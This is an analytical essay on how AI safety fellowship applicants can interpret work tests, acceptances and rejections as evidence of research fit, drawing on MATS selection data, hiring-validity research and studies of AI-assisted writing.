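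## Work tests and applications as evidence about oneself

Most fellowships give applicants a task before offering them a place, so people can learn about their fit from applying even if they don't get in. A *work test* is a task that resembles the job and is graded by someone who knows the job. Applicants find out what a few hours of the work are like, and they get a result. The result is harder to interpret because it depends on the number of places and the other applicants as well as on the person's work.

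### How a work test is built

Designers of work tests start with a task people do in the job. *Work Samples and Simulations*, hiring guidance from the US government's Office of Personnel Management, gives the example of applicants for administrative assistant jobs transcribing a memo at a workstation much like the real one. Research is harder to sample because so much of it takes months. One solution is to shrink a whole project. In *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results*, the applicant yeedrag (2025) describes a five-hour assessment for Astra, a fellowship in Berkeley, in which applicants receive a topic, come up with hypotheses, run experiments and prepare a 30-minute presentation. Another solution is to test one part of the job thoroughly. According to Hume's *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations*, Anthropic's performance engineers have used a take-home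 test since early 2024 in which candidates speed up code for a simulated chip. More than 1,000 people have completed it, and dozens of them now work at Anthropic.

A time limit makes answers comparable, but it also affects which skills count. In one of yeedrag's interviews, only about seven minutes were left for a coding problem. The applicant didn't finish it but explained the solution aloud, felt terrible afterwards, and still got an offer. A limit that short mostly tests quick thinking, while a take-home task due in a week favours people who have that week free.

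The grading guide lists in advance what strong and weak answers contain. Suppose the designer remembers a project in which a lie detector for AI models seemed to work 95% of the time, until someone noticed that the lies in the data were all longer than the true answers. Applicants see the data and the 95% figure, and have 45 minutes to write what they would do next. The guide might give most of the marks for noticing the difference in length and proposing a test with lies and truths of equal length, a few for asking to see more data, and none for proposing a bigger model. Without a guide, graders might disagree about whether to reward that insight or confident writing.

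OPM recommends work samples only for skills that people need on their first day, and warns against them for skills the employer will teach after hiring. Fellowships teach a lot, so a low score on something the fellowship would have taught mostly shows that the person wasn't ready for this round, not that they are a poor fit.

### Why apply widely

80,000 Hours' *How to get good at something useful* suggests applying to lots of jobs as an experiment and seeing which employers make an offer. It argues that employers are usually best placed to predict who will do well, because they have seen it happen many times. They still make plenty of mistakes. 80,000 Hours mentions a headhunting firm that reviewed 20,000 placements and found that around 40% of senior hires were gone within 18 months. One employer's decision is therefore noisy evidence of fit, so it helps to get decisions from several.

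yeedrag spent about 60 hours applying to seven programmes, including 22 hours on MATS and only three and a half on ERA, another fellowship. SPAR, Astra and ERA made offers, while MATS and a part-time programme called MARS said no. Astra and MATS saw the same CV and the same two referees. Someone with these results who had applied only to MATS might have concluded that they weren't ready for research, and someone who had applied only to Astra would have concluded the opposite.

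Applying takes time, which is a good reason not to do it endlessly. *Stop Applying And Get To Work* describes prioritizing applications for about seven months from March 2025 and becoming discouraged. It recommends that people in this position find something that needs doing and do it, provided they can motivate themselves and have enough savings. The 22 hours that yeedrag spent on MATS would have been enough for a small solo project, which would also have given the next reviewers something new to assess. But nobody evaluates a solo project by default, so it makes sense to alternate between projects and applications.

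### The research-taste test at MATS

Short projects reveal very little about research taste, so a test that tries to measure it in an afternoon would be useful if it worked. MATS used one for its summer 2026 cohort. MATS confirms on its own site that it gives empirical applicants standardised assessments, including one of research taste, and its programme page says it planned for 120 fellows and 100 mentors that summer. The test results, however, come from *MATS fellow selection*, an unsigned website dated 10 May 2026 that analyses application data and recommends changes to the process. The website has some errors. For example, its page *D4 — Work test score distributions & sub-score relationships* concludes that successful applicants did better than unsuccessful ones on a separate policy-writing test, but gives both groups the same average score, 3.2.

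In the taste test, applicants evaluated a hypothetical research direction. *My MATS 11.0 application experience* describes taking a taste test in the following round, which lasted about 90 minutes and used a fictional scenario. The main task was to suggest hypotheses and decide which follow-ups to do first, and it seemed to reward people who avoided overconfidence and ignored irrelevant details.

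MATS organises its mentors into streams, each with its own research agenda, and each stream ranks the applicants it wants to take. Another page of the unsigned site, *A5 — Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?*, compares the test's grades with these rankings.

| Grade on the taste test | People | Share that at least one stream ranked |
|---|---|---|
| Exceeds expectations | 55 | 47% |
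| Meets expectations | 173 | 28% |
| Near expectations | 91 | 21% |
| Below expectations | 50 | 12% |

A total of 393 people took the test, including 24 whom the graders suspected of misusing AI and labelled separately. People with higher grades were clearly more likely to make a stream's list, but more than half of those with the top grade didn't make any. About a quarter of the people who made a list had one of the two lowest grades.

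The site summarises the relationship with the AUC ("area under the curve"), which is the chance that a randomly chosen person ranked by a stream had a higher score than a randomly chosen person ranked by no stream. An AUC of 0.5 means the test is useless, and 1 means it separates the groups perfectly. The taste test's AUC was 0.634, with a 95% interval from 0.570 to 0.694, so it would put such a pair in the wrong order more than a third of the time. In the bell-curve model used earlier, a correlation of about 0.28 between test scores and mentors' overall preferences would produce this AUC.

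MATS also had language models score people's application materials, with half of the marks for research skills, 35% for technical skills and 15% for soft skills. Among the same 393 people, this score had an AUC of 0.624, almost the same as the test's, but the two scores had a correlation of only 0.03. The test seems more likely to measure something that CVs miss than to measure very little, because its two halves had a correlation of 0.64 with each other and mentors preferred people with higher scores. Using both scores together raised the AUC to 0.669 in *A2 — Do additional Stage-2 signals add value over the composite?*, although the interval for the improvement, −0.005 to 0.095, just includes zero. The near-zero correlation means that applicants can't predict how well they will do on a test like this from the strength of their CV.

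The test was optional, and about half of the empirical applicants at that stage skipped it. Streams ranked 26% of those who took it and only 11% of the others, and the test-takers also had better application materials on average. Someone outside this group who earned the top grade would probably have had less than a 47% chance of being ranked. Mentors also seem to have seen the scores, so some of the relationship between scores and rankings may come from mentors trusting the test. Even a perfect relationship would only show that the scores match mentors' forecasts of how applicants will do, because the analysis had no data on how the cohort went on to perform.

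### Reading an acceptance or a rejection

Suppose 1,000 people apply to a programme and 300 of them are well suited to its research. A well-suited person has a 20% chance of getting in and an unsuited one has a 2% chance, so the programme accepts 60 well-suited people and 14 unsuited ones. It rejects 240 who are well suited and 686 who aren't.

Someone who starts with a 30% chance of being well suited should therefore raise that estimate to 81% after an acceptance (60 out of 74), but lower it only to 26% after a rejection (240 out of 926). An acceptance multiplies the odds by ten and a rejection by about 0.82, so it would take about 11 independent rejections to cancel out one acceptance.

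The 81% estimate depends heavily on the programme rarely accepting unsuited people. If it accepted 6% of them, perhaps because they had famous referees, an acceptance would raise the estimate only to 59%. The estimate after a rejection would hardly change, at 27%.

A rejection is also weaker evidence of poor fit when a programme is more selective. MATS accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3% in summer 2025. If 30% of applicants were well suited in both years, and they were ten times as likely as the others to get in, a rejection would have lowered an applicant's estimated chance of being well suited from 30% to about 5% in 2022, but only to 28% in 2025. These estimates are only illustrative because the applicants have surely changed since 2022, but they show why advice from people who applied a few years ago can make a rejection sound worse than it is.

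For summer 2026, the unsigned site's *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?* shows where applicants dropped out and gives an acceptance rate of 5.7%, within the 4–7% range that MATS gives in its advice to applicants.

| Stage reached | People | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | |
| Passed the first screen | 1,991 | 90% |
| Reached review by mentors | 804 | 40% |
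| Interested at least one stream | 519 | 65% |
| Made at least one stream's ranking | 189 | 36% |
| Received an offer | 126 | 67% |

The 63 people who were ranked but received no offer went onto a waiting list. At least one stream wanted them, and they got further than 91% of applicants, so it would be a mistake for them to count the lack of an offer as evidence of poor fit.

The stage at which someone is rejected matters, even for people rejected at earlier stages. In the example with 1,000 applicants, suppose 70% of the well-suited people and 22% of the others reach mentor review, which gives about the same total share as at MATS. Of those the mentors then reject, 150 are well suited and 140 aren't, so an applicant rejected at this point should raise their estimate that they are well suited from 30% to 52%. Among people who never reach the mentors, 90 are well suited and 546 aren't, so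 their estimate should fall to 14%.

A MATS application gives less evidence about which direction to choose. About 6.4% of those who chose the empirical track got an offer, as did 5.2% of those who chose theory, but people can apply to several tracks at once. Many chose both of these, and their offer may have come from either. Someone who gets an empirical place and no theory place may have succeeded there only because that track had more mentors. Comments on the work submitted for each track would allow a much better comparison.

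### Repeated rejections

Five independent rejections would lower the estimate in the example from 30% to 13%, and ten would lower it to 5%. But most people apply with much the same CV, referees and project history each time, so whatever put off the first reviewer will often put off later reviewers too.

Suppose half of the well-suited people look unsuited on paper, perhaps because they did all their research in another field. Each time they apply, they have a 2% chance of being accepted, the same as people who are unsuited, while the other half have a 38% chance. The average for well-suited people is still 20%, but a long run of rejections is now weaker evidence that someone is unsuited.

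| Result | If every application is independent | If half of well-suited people look unsuited on paper |
|---|---|---|
| One rejection | 26% | 26% |
| Five rejections | 13% | 19% |
| Ten rejections | 5% | 18% |

After five rejections with the same materials, five more barely change a person's estimate of their fit. They mostly confirm that the application doesn't work, which the person already knew. The person would learn more by changing the application, for example by finishing a relevant project or asking a different referee.

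SPAR's acceptance rates suggest that different mentors' decisions about the same applicant are correlated. In autumn 2025, SPAR accepted 13% of people who applied to one or two projects, 20% of those who applied to three to five, and 33% of those who applied to six to ten. If every application had the same independent chance of success, and people in these groups sent about 1.5, 4 and 8 applications on average, the 13% would imply rates of about 31% and 52% for the larger groups. The actual rates are much lower, which could be because several mentors reject the same people for the same reasons, though people who send many applications may also spend less time on each.

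The results of returning MATS applicants are encouraging. In the summer 2026 round, streams ranked 15.2% of returning applicants and 6.2% of first-timers, according to *B8 — Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?*. This doesn't show that reapplying improves anyone's chances, because people who have made no progress may not reapply. But the result would be surprising if an earlier rejection usually meant that someone was unsuited. The site plays down the difference among empirical applicants whom mentors reviewed, but the rates in that group were still 25.9% for returning applicants and 14.6% for first-timers. MATS says that an earlier application doesn't count against anyone and that it routinely accepts people who have applied many times.

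*My experience applying to MATS 6.0* describes an applicant who failed to get in during earlier rounds, then got 12 interviews and five offers in 2024. The applicant had wondered whether applying to more mentors would have helped, but came to think the main obstacle had been a lack of exciting AI safety research on the CV. In 2024, two AI safety projects seemed to interest mentors more than anything else on it. Even in this unusually successful round, seven of the 12 interviews did not lead to offers, and the applicant came to see rejection after a reasonably good interview as normal. A mentor might interview nine people out of 200 for a single place, so eight would be rejected however good they all were.

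One acceptance can outweigh many rejections. *My MATS 11.0 application experience* reports rejections from eight of nine MATS streams and from two other fellowships, and an acceptance from the ninth stream. If each application had a 20% chance of success for someone who is a good fit and 2% for someone who isn't, these results would raise an applicant's estimate of being a good fit from 30% to only 36%. But a single stream has very few places, so the chances may be lower. At 5% and 0.5%, the same results would raise the estimate to 73%.

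Some rejections have nothing to do with the person's work. yeedrag first received an email saying that every SPAR project had rejected the application. Two mentors who had held interviews then got in touch, surprised, and yeedrag learned that there had been a misunderstanding about the selection process. In *Thoughts on interviewing candidates for AI safety*, an applicant who eventually got into MATS describes monitoring software that cancelled a timed test without explanation, and another test that worked only over a mobile phone connection for three hours. The same applicant complains that fellowships often set deadlines on the same weekend, which makes good people with full-time jobs look worse than they are.

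### Getting more out of an application

A yes or no leaves out most of what the graders learned. Applicants can ask which stage they reached, how their work test compared with other applicants', and what a stronger answer would have contained.

Programmes differ in how much feedback they give rejected applicants. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* (2026) reviews rejection letters from more than 20 organisations. A few gave almost no feedback, and almost all encouraged people to reapply, so a particular applicant can infer very little from that encouragement. But one person who reached the third stage at MATS received long comments on their work test. A language model wrote much of those comments, so it would be sensible to check the main criticisms with a researcher before acting on them. Lateral Workshop, a smaller programme, sends its strongest unsuccessful applicants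 a separate email to let them know they were among the strongest.

The same review distinguishes between near misses, people who need more training, and people who applied to the wrong track. Applicants can ask which group they are in. A near miss is a reason to apply again soon, while someone who needs training could take a course or do a project. "Wrong track" is the most interesting answer for someone choosing a direction, though it may only mean that their CV fits another track better.

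Some organisations won't give applicants individual feedback because it takes time or they worry about legal complaints. One commenter on the review suggests that they could instead describe in general what separated strong answers from weak ones. Applicants can ask for this description and mark their own answer against it.

Keeping a copy of everything submitted helps, because applicants may not be told how they did. *My MATS 11.0 application experience* reports that its writer never learned their score on the taste test, and many other applicants won't learn theirs either. If the programme allows people to share the task, a researcher can grade the applicant's answer alongside a couple of friends' answers, without knowing who wrote which. The applicant should write down their own guess at the grade first. Both yeedrag and the MATS 11.0 applicant thought they had done badly and then received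 offers, so feeling that a test went badly is poor evidence that it did.

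## How well early results predict later research performance

The earlier calculations used r = 0.33 as the validity of a short work sample. This figure comes from hiring research, where the usual figure until 2022 was 0.54. The reasons for the drop affect how much a beginner should rely on any such number, and some of the same problems appear in the much smaller set of data on alignment researchers.

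### Why 0.54 became 0.33

In 1998, the psychologists Frank Schmidt and John Hunter summarised the evidence on 19 ways of choosing employees. Their paper became the standard reference, with more than 6,500 citations. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues re-examined the evidence in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (2022) and lowered most of the estimates. Their follow-up, *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (2023), sets the old and new estimates side by side. Validity varies between workplaces, so the last column gives the level it exceeds in about nine out of ten of them.

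| Method | 1998 | 2022 | Exceeded in 90% of settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview (planned questions) | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.18 |
| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.23 |
| Work sample | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| Cognitive ability test | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.13 |
| Match between interests and job | 0.10 | 0.24 | −0.08 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 | −0.01 |
| Years of experience | 0.18 | 0.07 | −0.07 |

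The figure for work samples fell because better data became available. Schmidt and Hunter had relied on a 1974 review. Sackett and colleagues used a 2005 analysis of 54 studies, which found an average correlation of 0.26 between work-sample scores and measured performance. They raised this to 0.33 because measures of performance are noisy. Two supervisors' ratings of the same employee typically correlate at only 0.5 to 0.6. Dividing the raw correlation by the square root of this agreement gives an estimate of how well the test predicts real performance rather than one supervisor's opinion of it. For someone who wants to predict their own supervisor's opinion, 0.26 is the more relevant figure.

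In 53 of the 54 studies, the people taking the test already had the job. These studies found that employees who are doing well tend to do well on a sample of their work. None of them tested beginners and followed up later, so 0.33 probably overstates how well a test predicts someone's performance five years later. The averages also cover many kinds of job, and none is specific to research.

### Range restriction

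*Range restriction* distorts a correlation when researchers measure only people who passed a selection. If a programme admits only people with excellent coding scores, its fellows will all have similar scores, so those scores can't explain much of the difference between good and bad fellows. Coding skill might still matter a great deal among all applicants.

The simplest case is a programme that selects on the test score alone. Let r be the correlation among all applicants, and let u be the standard deviation of scores among those admitted, divided by the standard deviation among applicants. The correlation among those admitted is then

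r × u / √(1 − r²(1 − u²))

Admitting only the top half of applicants reduces the standard deviation of their test scores to 0.60 of its original size. A test with a true validity of 0.5 would then show a correlation of only 0.33 among the people admitted. If the programme took the top 5%, the standard deviation would fall to about 0.37 of its original size, and a test with a true validity of 0.33 would show a correlation of only 0.13. With a few dozen people, nobody could distinguish a correlation of 0.13 from zero.

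Selection can also happen before anyone is rejected, because of who chooses to apply. *Yale EA's fellowship application scores were not predictive* reports that a student effective altruism group's scores for applicants did not predict how engaged they later became. The group explained that it had admitted most applicants in some rounds, so its own choices had not narrowed the range of scores much. A commenter replied that the applicants might all have been keen enough already for the scores to make little difference. The same could be true of people who apply to alignment fellowships.

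### The dispute over corrections

Researchers who know u can reverse the formula to estimate the validity among applicants. Much of the old figure for structured interviews comes from this correction. In the analysis that Schmidt and Hunter used, the raw correlation was 0.28. It rose to 0.37 after correcting for noisy ratings, then to 0.51 after correcting for range restriction.

Sackett and colleagues argue that corrections like this one were usually too large. Analysts had calculated u from studies in which employers hired people using the test, then applied it to every study. But around 80% of the studies tested existing employees, who had usually been hired by some other method, which narrows the range of test scores much less. If the two methods correlate 0.5 and the employer hires the top 30%, the standard deviation of the test scores falls only to 0.90 of its value among applicants.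 For structured interviews, Sackett and colleagues dropped the correction, added a newer analysis with higher results, and got 0.42.

Mendoza and Le (2023), in *To correct or not to correct for range restriction*, object to leaving out the correction for all studies of existing employees, because missing information about restriction doesn't mean that there was none. They report that u is typically around 0.7 for cognitive tests. They would estimate the spread among applicants from national data and reduce it somewhat, because applicants for the same job are more alike than the whole workforce.

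In *A reply to commentaries*, Sackett, Berry and colleagues favour correcting for range restriction whenever the necessary information exists. They also cite an older review of cognitive tests that supports their view. The average correlation with performance was 0.34 when existing employees took the test, 0.30 when applicants took it but employers ignored the scores, and 0.26 when employers used the scores to hire. The last figure would have no obvious reason to be the lowest if restriction were equally severe in all three cases.

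The dispute matters fairly little for someone using a work sample to judge their fit, because the figure stays within the range of 0.33 to 0.5 used in the earlier tables either way. Sackett and colleagues did not correct the figure of 0.33 for range restriction, and they think that restriction in studies of existing employees usually calls for an increase of less than 10%. If u were instead 0.7, as Oh and colleagues report for cognitive tests, the simple formula would raise 0.33 to about 0.45.

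### How well people rate themselves

People's ratings of their own ability are also easy to collect. Zell and Krizan (2014), in *Do People Have Insight Into Their Abilities?*, combined 22 meta-analyses (studies that pool the results of other studies) and found an average correlation of 0.29 between these ratings and actual performance.

Self-ratings look almost as good as a work sample, but they were more accurate for specific skills than for broad ones, and for tasks that were familiar, simple or objectively scored. A newcomer who asks "would I be good at theory?" is judging a broad ability in unfamiliar, complicated work. After a day of working on proofs, they could ask "could I have found that gap without help?", which they are much more likely to answer correctly.

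The correlation of 0.29 also doesn't measure general overconfidence, because it would be the same if everyone overrated themselves by the same amount. A self-rating is still worth combining with a work sample. If the two correlate at 0.3, their average has a validity of about 0.38, compared with 0.33 for the work sample alone. The person should write down their rating before hearing the work sample's result, or the rating will just repeat it.

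### The coding test at MATS

The most detailed data on alignment researchers come from *MATS fellow selection*, the unsigned analysis from May 2026. For three cohorts, it compares fellows' applications with their later ratings from mentors. One of its pages, *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?*, covers a commercial coding test that applicants took. The test predicted who got in, with an AUC of 0.70 to 0.78 (0.5 is chance), but among fellows it did not predict mentors' ratings.

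| Cohort | Applicants | AUC for admission | Fellows rated | Correlation with ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seventh | 499 | 0.71 | 57 | −0.11 |
| Eighth | 894 | 0.70 | 70 | −0.18 |
| Ninth | 924 | 0.78 | 71 | 0.02 |

The link between coding scores and admission is partly circular, because reviewers could see the scores and probably used them. The analysis also counts a score as zero if the applicant cheated, so any cheaters MATS rejected would make the test look better at predicting admission.

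Across the three cohorts combined, the average correlation between test scores and ratings is about −0.09, with a 95% interval from roughly −0.23 to 0.06. The unsigned analysis calls this lack of prediction robust and recommends dropping the test or giving it less weight. That may be sensible for MATS, which chooses among people who are mostly good at coding already. But the result doesn't show that coding ability is unimportant for someone deciding whether to do empirical work.

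One reason is that MATS selects people on several strengths. Someone with a weak coding score usually gets in only with another strength, such as excellent earlier research, while someone with a very high score can get in with less. Among the fellows, the weaker coders will therefore tend to be better researchers in other ways, which can cancel out the benefit of coding skill.

A rough calculation shows how much this could hide. Let k be the share of the variance in selectors' overall judgement that disappears when they keep only the best applicants. Among those admitted, the covariance between coding scores and performance is

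r(coding, performance) − k × r(coding, judgement) × r(judgement, performance)

MATS admitted about a tenth of the applicants in these data, which makes k about 0.83. The AUCs imply that coding scores correlated around 0.45 with the selectors' judgement. Suppose that judgement correlated 0.5 with performance, slightly above the average of 0.47 that Sackett and colleagues found across combinations of common hiring methods. The second part of the expression is then 0.83 × 0.45 × 0.5, or about 0.19, so a coding test with a true validity of 0.19 would appear useless.

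However, a true validity of 0.33 would still produce an observed correlation of about 0.18, well above the pooled interval. On these assumptions, the MATS data count against a validity higher than about 0.24, but they are consistent with both a weakly useful test and a useless one.

The separate ratings hint at a selection effect. Mentors scored fellows on four qualities, including "mission alignment", or commitment to the programme's aims. Coding scores correlated negatively with this rating in all three cohorts (−0.29, −0.33 and −0.14). Weaker coders may have needed to show more commitment to get in. This is more plausible than the idea that learning to code makes people care less about AI safety.

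The ratings also don't separate a fellow's different strengths well, since they mostly reflect the mentor's overall impression. In *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?*, a single factor accounts for 60% to 69% of the variation in the four scores, compared with 25% if they were unrelated. A coding test might predict how quickly someone builds experiments without predicting whether their mentor is impressed, and that would be hard to detect in these data.

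### How much applications explain

Another page, *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?*, uses everything that reviewers could express as a number. For the seventh cohort, this meant the coding score, level of education, and number of skills applicants claimed at each of three levels. For the next two cohorts, it also included reviewers' scores for research independence, publications, technical execution and motivation. The page reports R², the share of the variation in mentors' ratings that these features together explain.

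Part of any such figure is noise, because a statistical model with enough predictors and few enough people will fit patterns in random numbers. Even if none of the predictors had any real connection with the ratings, R² would average the number of predictors divided by n − 1, where n is the number of people. The last column shows the figures after the standard adjustment for this.

| Cohort | People | Predictors | Variation explained | Expected from noise alone | After adjustment |
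|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seventh | 57 | 5 | 8% | 9% | 0% |
| Eighth | 67 | 9 | 34% | 14% | 23% |
| Ninth | 55 | 9 | 26% | 17% | 12% |

The seventh cohort's result is no better than chance. Noise would produce a result as high as the ninth cohort's about one time in ten, so that one is only suggestive. The eighth cohort's result would be very unlikely without some real connection. (The page's own summary says that features explain less than 25% in every cohort, which its table contradicts.)

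An adjusted 23% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.48, and 12% to about 0.34. These correlations are similar to those for the best hiring methods, and they come from people MATS had already selected. The unsigned analysis is more pessimistic and describes fine distinctions among the strongest applicants as "largely guesswork". It is right that nobody should take their exact rank seriously, but a carefully read application may be about as informative as a good work sample.

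The results improved when reviewers' scores were added to the data, and according to the page, research independence looked useful in both cohorts that included it. The samples are small, so this is weak evidence, but it makes sense because someone who has finished a project without step-by-step instructions has already done some of what mentors will later rate.

Knowing that an applicant has a well-placed referee doesn't seem to help much in predicting how well they will do. *Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?* finds that ninth-cohort fellows with a referee from an AI safety organisation had an average rating of 7.65 out of 10, compared with 7.31 for the others. Adding information about such referees to a model that already included reviewers' scores did not improve its predictions. People without contacts in the field may find it harder to get in, but that doesn't mean they would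 do worse once there.

Fellows who want to know how they did face a similar problem, because different measures of their performance are only weakly correlated. During the programme, reviewers also grade each fellow's research plan. *Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?* reports that these grades correlated at 0.23, 0.11 and 0.06 with mentors' ratings in the three cohorts, and close to zero with whether fellows later published. Mentors and reviewers may be judging different things, since a fellow can write an excellent plan but be slow to carry it out. A fellow with a poor grade for their plan and a good rating from their mentor could learn more by asking what each was judging than by assuming that one of them was wrong.

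*Do application features predict post-program publications?*, part of the same analysis, reports AUCs of 0.72 to 0.78 in four cohorts for models that predict publications from applications. However, the models were tested on the same people they were fitted to, and one cohort has only 21 people. With samples of this size, random numbers in place of the application features would produce AUCs of about 0.7 to 0.9, so the results are no evidence that applications predict publications. Fellows in the latest cohort had also had only about six months to publish.

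### An independent five-hour test

Anthropic and OpenAI jointly run one of the MATS streams and give applicants a five-hour take-home task in research engineering. The task's designers worked independently of MATS's scoring system, so the results can help check whether two assessments of the same people agree. *Does our composite predict an external work-test score?* reports the results for 87 people who completed the task in the summer 2026 round.

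Their overall application score had a correlation of 0.05 with their result on the task, with a 95% interval from −0.17 to 0.26. The coding test's correlation was slightly higher, at 0.15, but its interval of −0.08 to 0.36 also includes zero. A study with a sample of 87 would fail to detect a true correlation of 0.2 slightly more than half the time, so these results don't rule out a weak relationship.

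The selection problem is severe here. The stream invited around 100 people to do the task, out of about 600 applicants who had already passed earlier stages. Applicants with higher marks for mathematics were more likely to finish in the bottom half, and the result is strong enough that it probably isn't due to chance. Being good at mathematics presumably doesn't make people worse at engineering, but selection alone could produce this pattern if applicants with modest mathematics had to be strong engineers to get an invitation, much as it could with coding and commitment.

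The task clearly mattered to the people running the stream. The six people who got an offer scored 31.8 on average, while the 80 who were turned down after taking it averaged 22.2. Yet about 23 of those 80 were ranked by at least one stream. Someone who fails a demanding engineering task learns something about their fit for similar jobs, but other mentors doing empirical work may still want them. Nobody has yet compared the results with how well the fellows did afterwards, so the study can't show which assessment better predicted their performance.

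### Scientists' careers over the long run

*Admissions to MD-PhD programs* (Brass, Tomaiuolo and colleagues, 2025) followed people for much longer than a 12-week fellowship. These American programmes train doctors who also do research, and take about eight years. The study used data on 4,659 graduates of 80 programmes, all of whom had finished their later clinical training, and more detailed records of 593 people at two universities.

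The researchers tried to predict outcomes from university grades, medical school admission test scores, time between college and the programme, age, sex and other background factors. None of these predicted whether people would finish within eight years, end up in a research-oriented workplace, or spend at least half of their time on research. Comparing only the top and bottom fifths for grades or test scores didn't reveal a difference either. Most applicants now take time out before starting, and nearly all of those who do spend it working in research. The length of this gap didn't predict who would stay in research, although programme directors generally think that taking time out to do research predicts commitment.

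At the two universities, the admissions committees' overall scores, which took account of interviews, didn't improve predictions of which students would drop out or how much students would publish. The number of papers people wrote during their doctorates and the prestige of the journals didn't predict whether they later worked in research. That part of the study had only 255 people, so it could have missed a modest effect.

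Range restriction may explain part of this result, because everyone in the study had won a place and the national data included only people who graduated. It probably doesn't explain all of it, since grades among these graduates ran from 2.09 to the maximum of 4.00. The bigger problem is that many of the outcomes reflect what people chose to do. They count a gifted researcher who prefers treating patients as a failure and a mediocre one who stays at a university as a success. The study is therefore good evidence that early marks don't predict who will stay in research, but weaker evidence that they don't predict who will be good at it.

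Wang, Jones and Wang (2019), in *Early-career setback and future career impact*, compared junior scientists who narrowly missed a major grant from the US National Institutes of Health with others who narrowly won one. A near miss made scientists more likely to leave the agency's grant system, with more than a 10% chance of disappearing from it for good. But those who stayed later produced work with more impact than the narrow winners did. The researchers checked whether this was because weaker scientists had dropped out, and concluded that this probably wasn't the full explanation.

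The study compares people whose scores were nearly the same, so it doesn't show how well a large difference in reviewers' scores predicts later work, and the scores could still be useful for that. It also doesn't show that failure is good for everyone, because the people who left might have done well if they had won. People who narrowly miss a place can do excellent work later, but some quit before they find out whether they would.

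### Months, years and different directions

Among the tests people can do themselves, a sample of the actual work has the best support as a predictor of performance over the next few months. A reviewer's judgement of whether someone can do research independently is a promising addition, and an honest self-rating of a specific skill also has some predictive value. Among people who can all code reasonably well, coding scores seem to be a poor predictor of who will do best. No measure in these studies has a good record of predicting performance over many years.

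Even an accurate test should predict performance less well as time passes, because people learn at different rates, change supervisors and run into different problems. Suppose a test has a correlation of 0.33 with performance this year, and performance in each year has a correlation of 0.9 with the year before. If each year's changes are independent, the test's correlation with performance will be about 0.19 after five years and 0.12 after ten. These numbers are only an illustration, but the decline is a reason to judge fit by a recent project, even when an older one went better.

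These studies are also limited as a guide to choosing a direction, because none of them compares one person's fit for different kinds of research. They compare people with each other, mostly within a single job or programme. The closest exception in the hiring research is the match between a person's interests and their job, which has an average validity of 0.24. But this depends heavily on the setting, and the correlation is sometimes negative.

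To learn how well tests distinguish between directions, researchers would need to give the same people samples of empirical, theoretical and conceptual work, then see how they later performed in more than one of these directions. Few people do all three for long enough. Without such a study, it is easy to read too much into one good result. Suppose scores on a coding project have a correlation of 0.33 with performance in empirical work and 0.25 with performance in theory, because persistence and clear thinking help in both. Someone who scores one standard deviation above average on the project should expect to be 0.33 standard deviations above average in empirical work and 0.25 in theory. That is a good reason to try research, but it favours empirical work over theory by only 0.08 standard deviations.

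## What a test measures when AI does part of the work

Most of the evidence on how well tests predict performance comes from people who took the tests without AI. When people can use AI, a good write-up or a working program no longer shows that they could have produced it alone, so a score may reflect the tool more than the person. But AI has also changed the work itself, so a test without it may measure skills that researchers no longer need. Banning AI makes the score easier to interpret but the test less like the job.

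### When the score reflects the tool

*nielsrolf's shortform* describes reviewing more than 100 applications in a week in 2026, almost all of them polished with Anthropic's Claude. The rules allowed this, and applicants disclosed it. The reviewer came to treat phrases like "genuinely interesting" as noise, because they appeared whether or not the idea was good, and concluded that allowing AI had been a mistake. Using AI didn't help the applicants either, since their answers looked like dozens of others.

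Writing can reveal less about a person's ability when AI helps produce it. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) examines proposals for coding jobs on Freelancer.com, a site where employers hire people for one-off jobs. It estimates that before AI writing tools spread, the correlation between workers' ability and how closely they tailored their proposals to the job was 0.55. The paper infers ability from a model of the market, so this figure isn't directly comparable with the validities of hiring tests. After the tools spread, tailoring no longer predicted whether hired workers would complete the job.

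*Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) looked at more than 5 million cover letters from the same site. After the site launched its own AI writing tool, the correlation between tailoring and hearing back from an employer fell by 52%. It also fell for letters written without the tool, presumably because employers couldn't tell the two kinds apart. Employers gave more weight to workers' track records, which probably hurt newcomers. But the researchers found no sign that fewer jobs were completed overall, so employers may have coped fairly well.

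Fellowship applicants should therefore read less into the rejection of a written application than they once could, even if they wrote every word themselves. A finished project or a reference from someone who has worked with them is now more valuable by comparison.

AI writing is common in fellowship applications too. *Did AI-detected text in applications hurt outcomes?*, part of the unsigned analysis of MATS data, reports that 37% of summer 2026 applicants had at least one answer that a detector rated as almost certainly AI-written. Among people who answered one question that nearly everyone completed, mentors later ranked 5.1% of those whose answer got this rating, compared with 9.7% of those whose answer looked fully human. The detector makes mistakes, especially with people who use AI to correct their English. The analysis also doesn't show whether reviewers penalised AI writing or whether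 these applications were weaker anyway.

The research-taste test at MATS gives a clearer example of a score that reflects the AI's ability rather than the applicant's. The 24 people whom graders suspected of misusing AI averaged 64.2 points, almost the same as the 64.4 averaged by the 55 people with the top grade. Yet mentors ranked only three of the 24, or 12%, compared with 47% of the top group. The mentors seem to have ignored the scores, although the suspected cheating or something else in the applications may also have put them off.

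A score of 64 obtained this way is useless to someone trying to learn about their own taste. Such a score also raises the question of how much the exercise measures a skill people still need to supply. The 24 aren't a fair sample of what AI can do, since graders may have been more likely to notice some kinds of AI answer than others. But if a model can suggest hypotheses and rank follow-ups as well as the best applicants, a good unaided score is weaker evidence of what a person would add to a project.

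How much AI help weakens a test depends on how far it reduces the differences in people's work that come from fit, compared with those that come from luck. Suppose a test has a validity of 0.33. If AI halves the differences that come from fit but leaves the effects of luck unchanged, the validity falls to about 0.17. But AI can also reduce the effects of luck, for example by fixing in minutes a broken installation that would have taken someone an afternoon. If it halved both, the validity would stay at 0.33.

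### When the test measures an outdated skill

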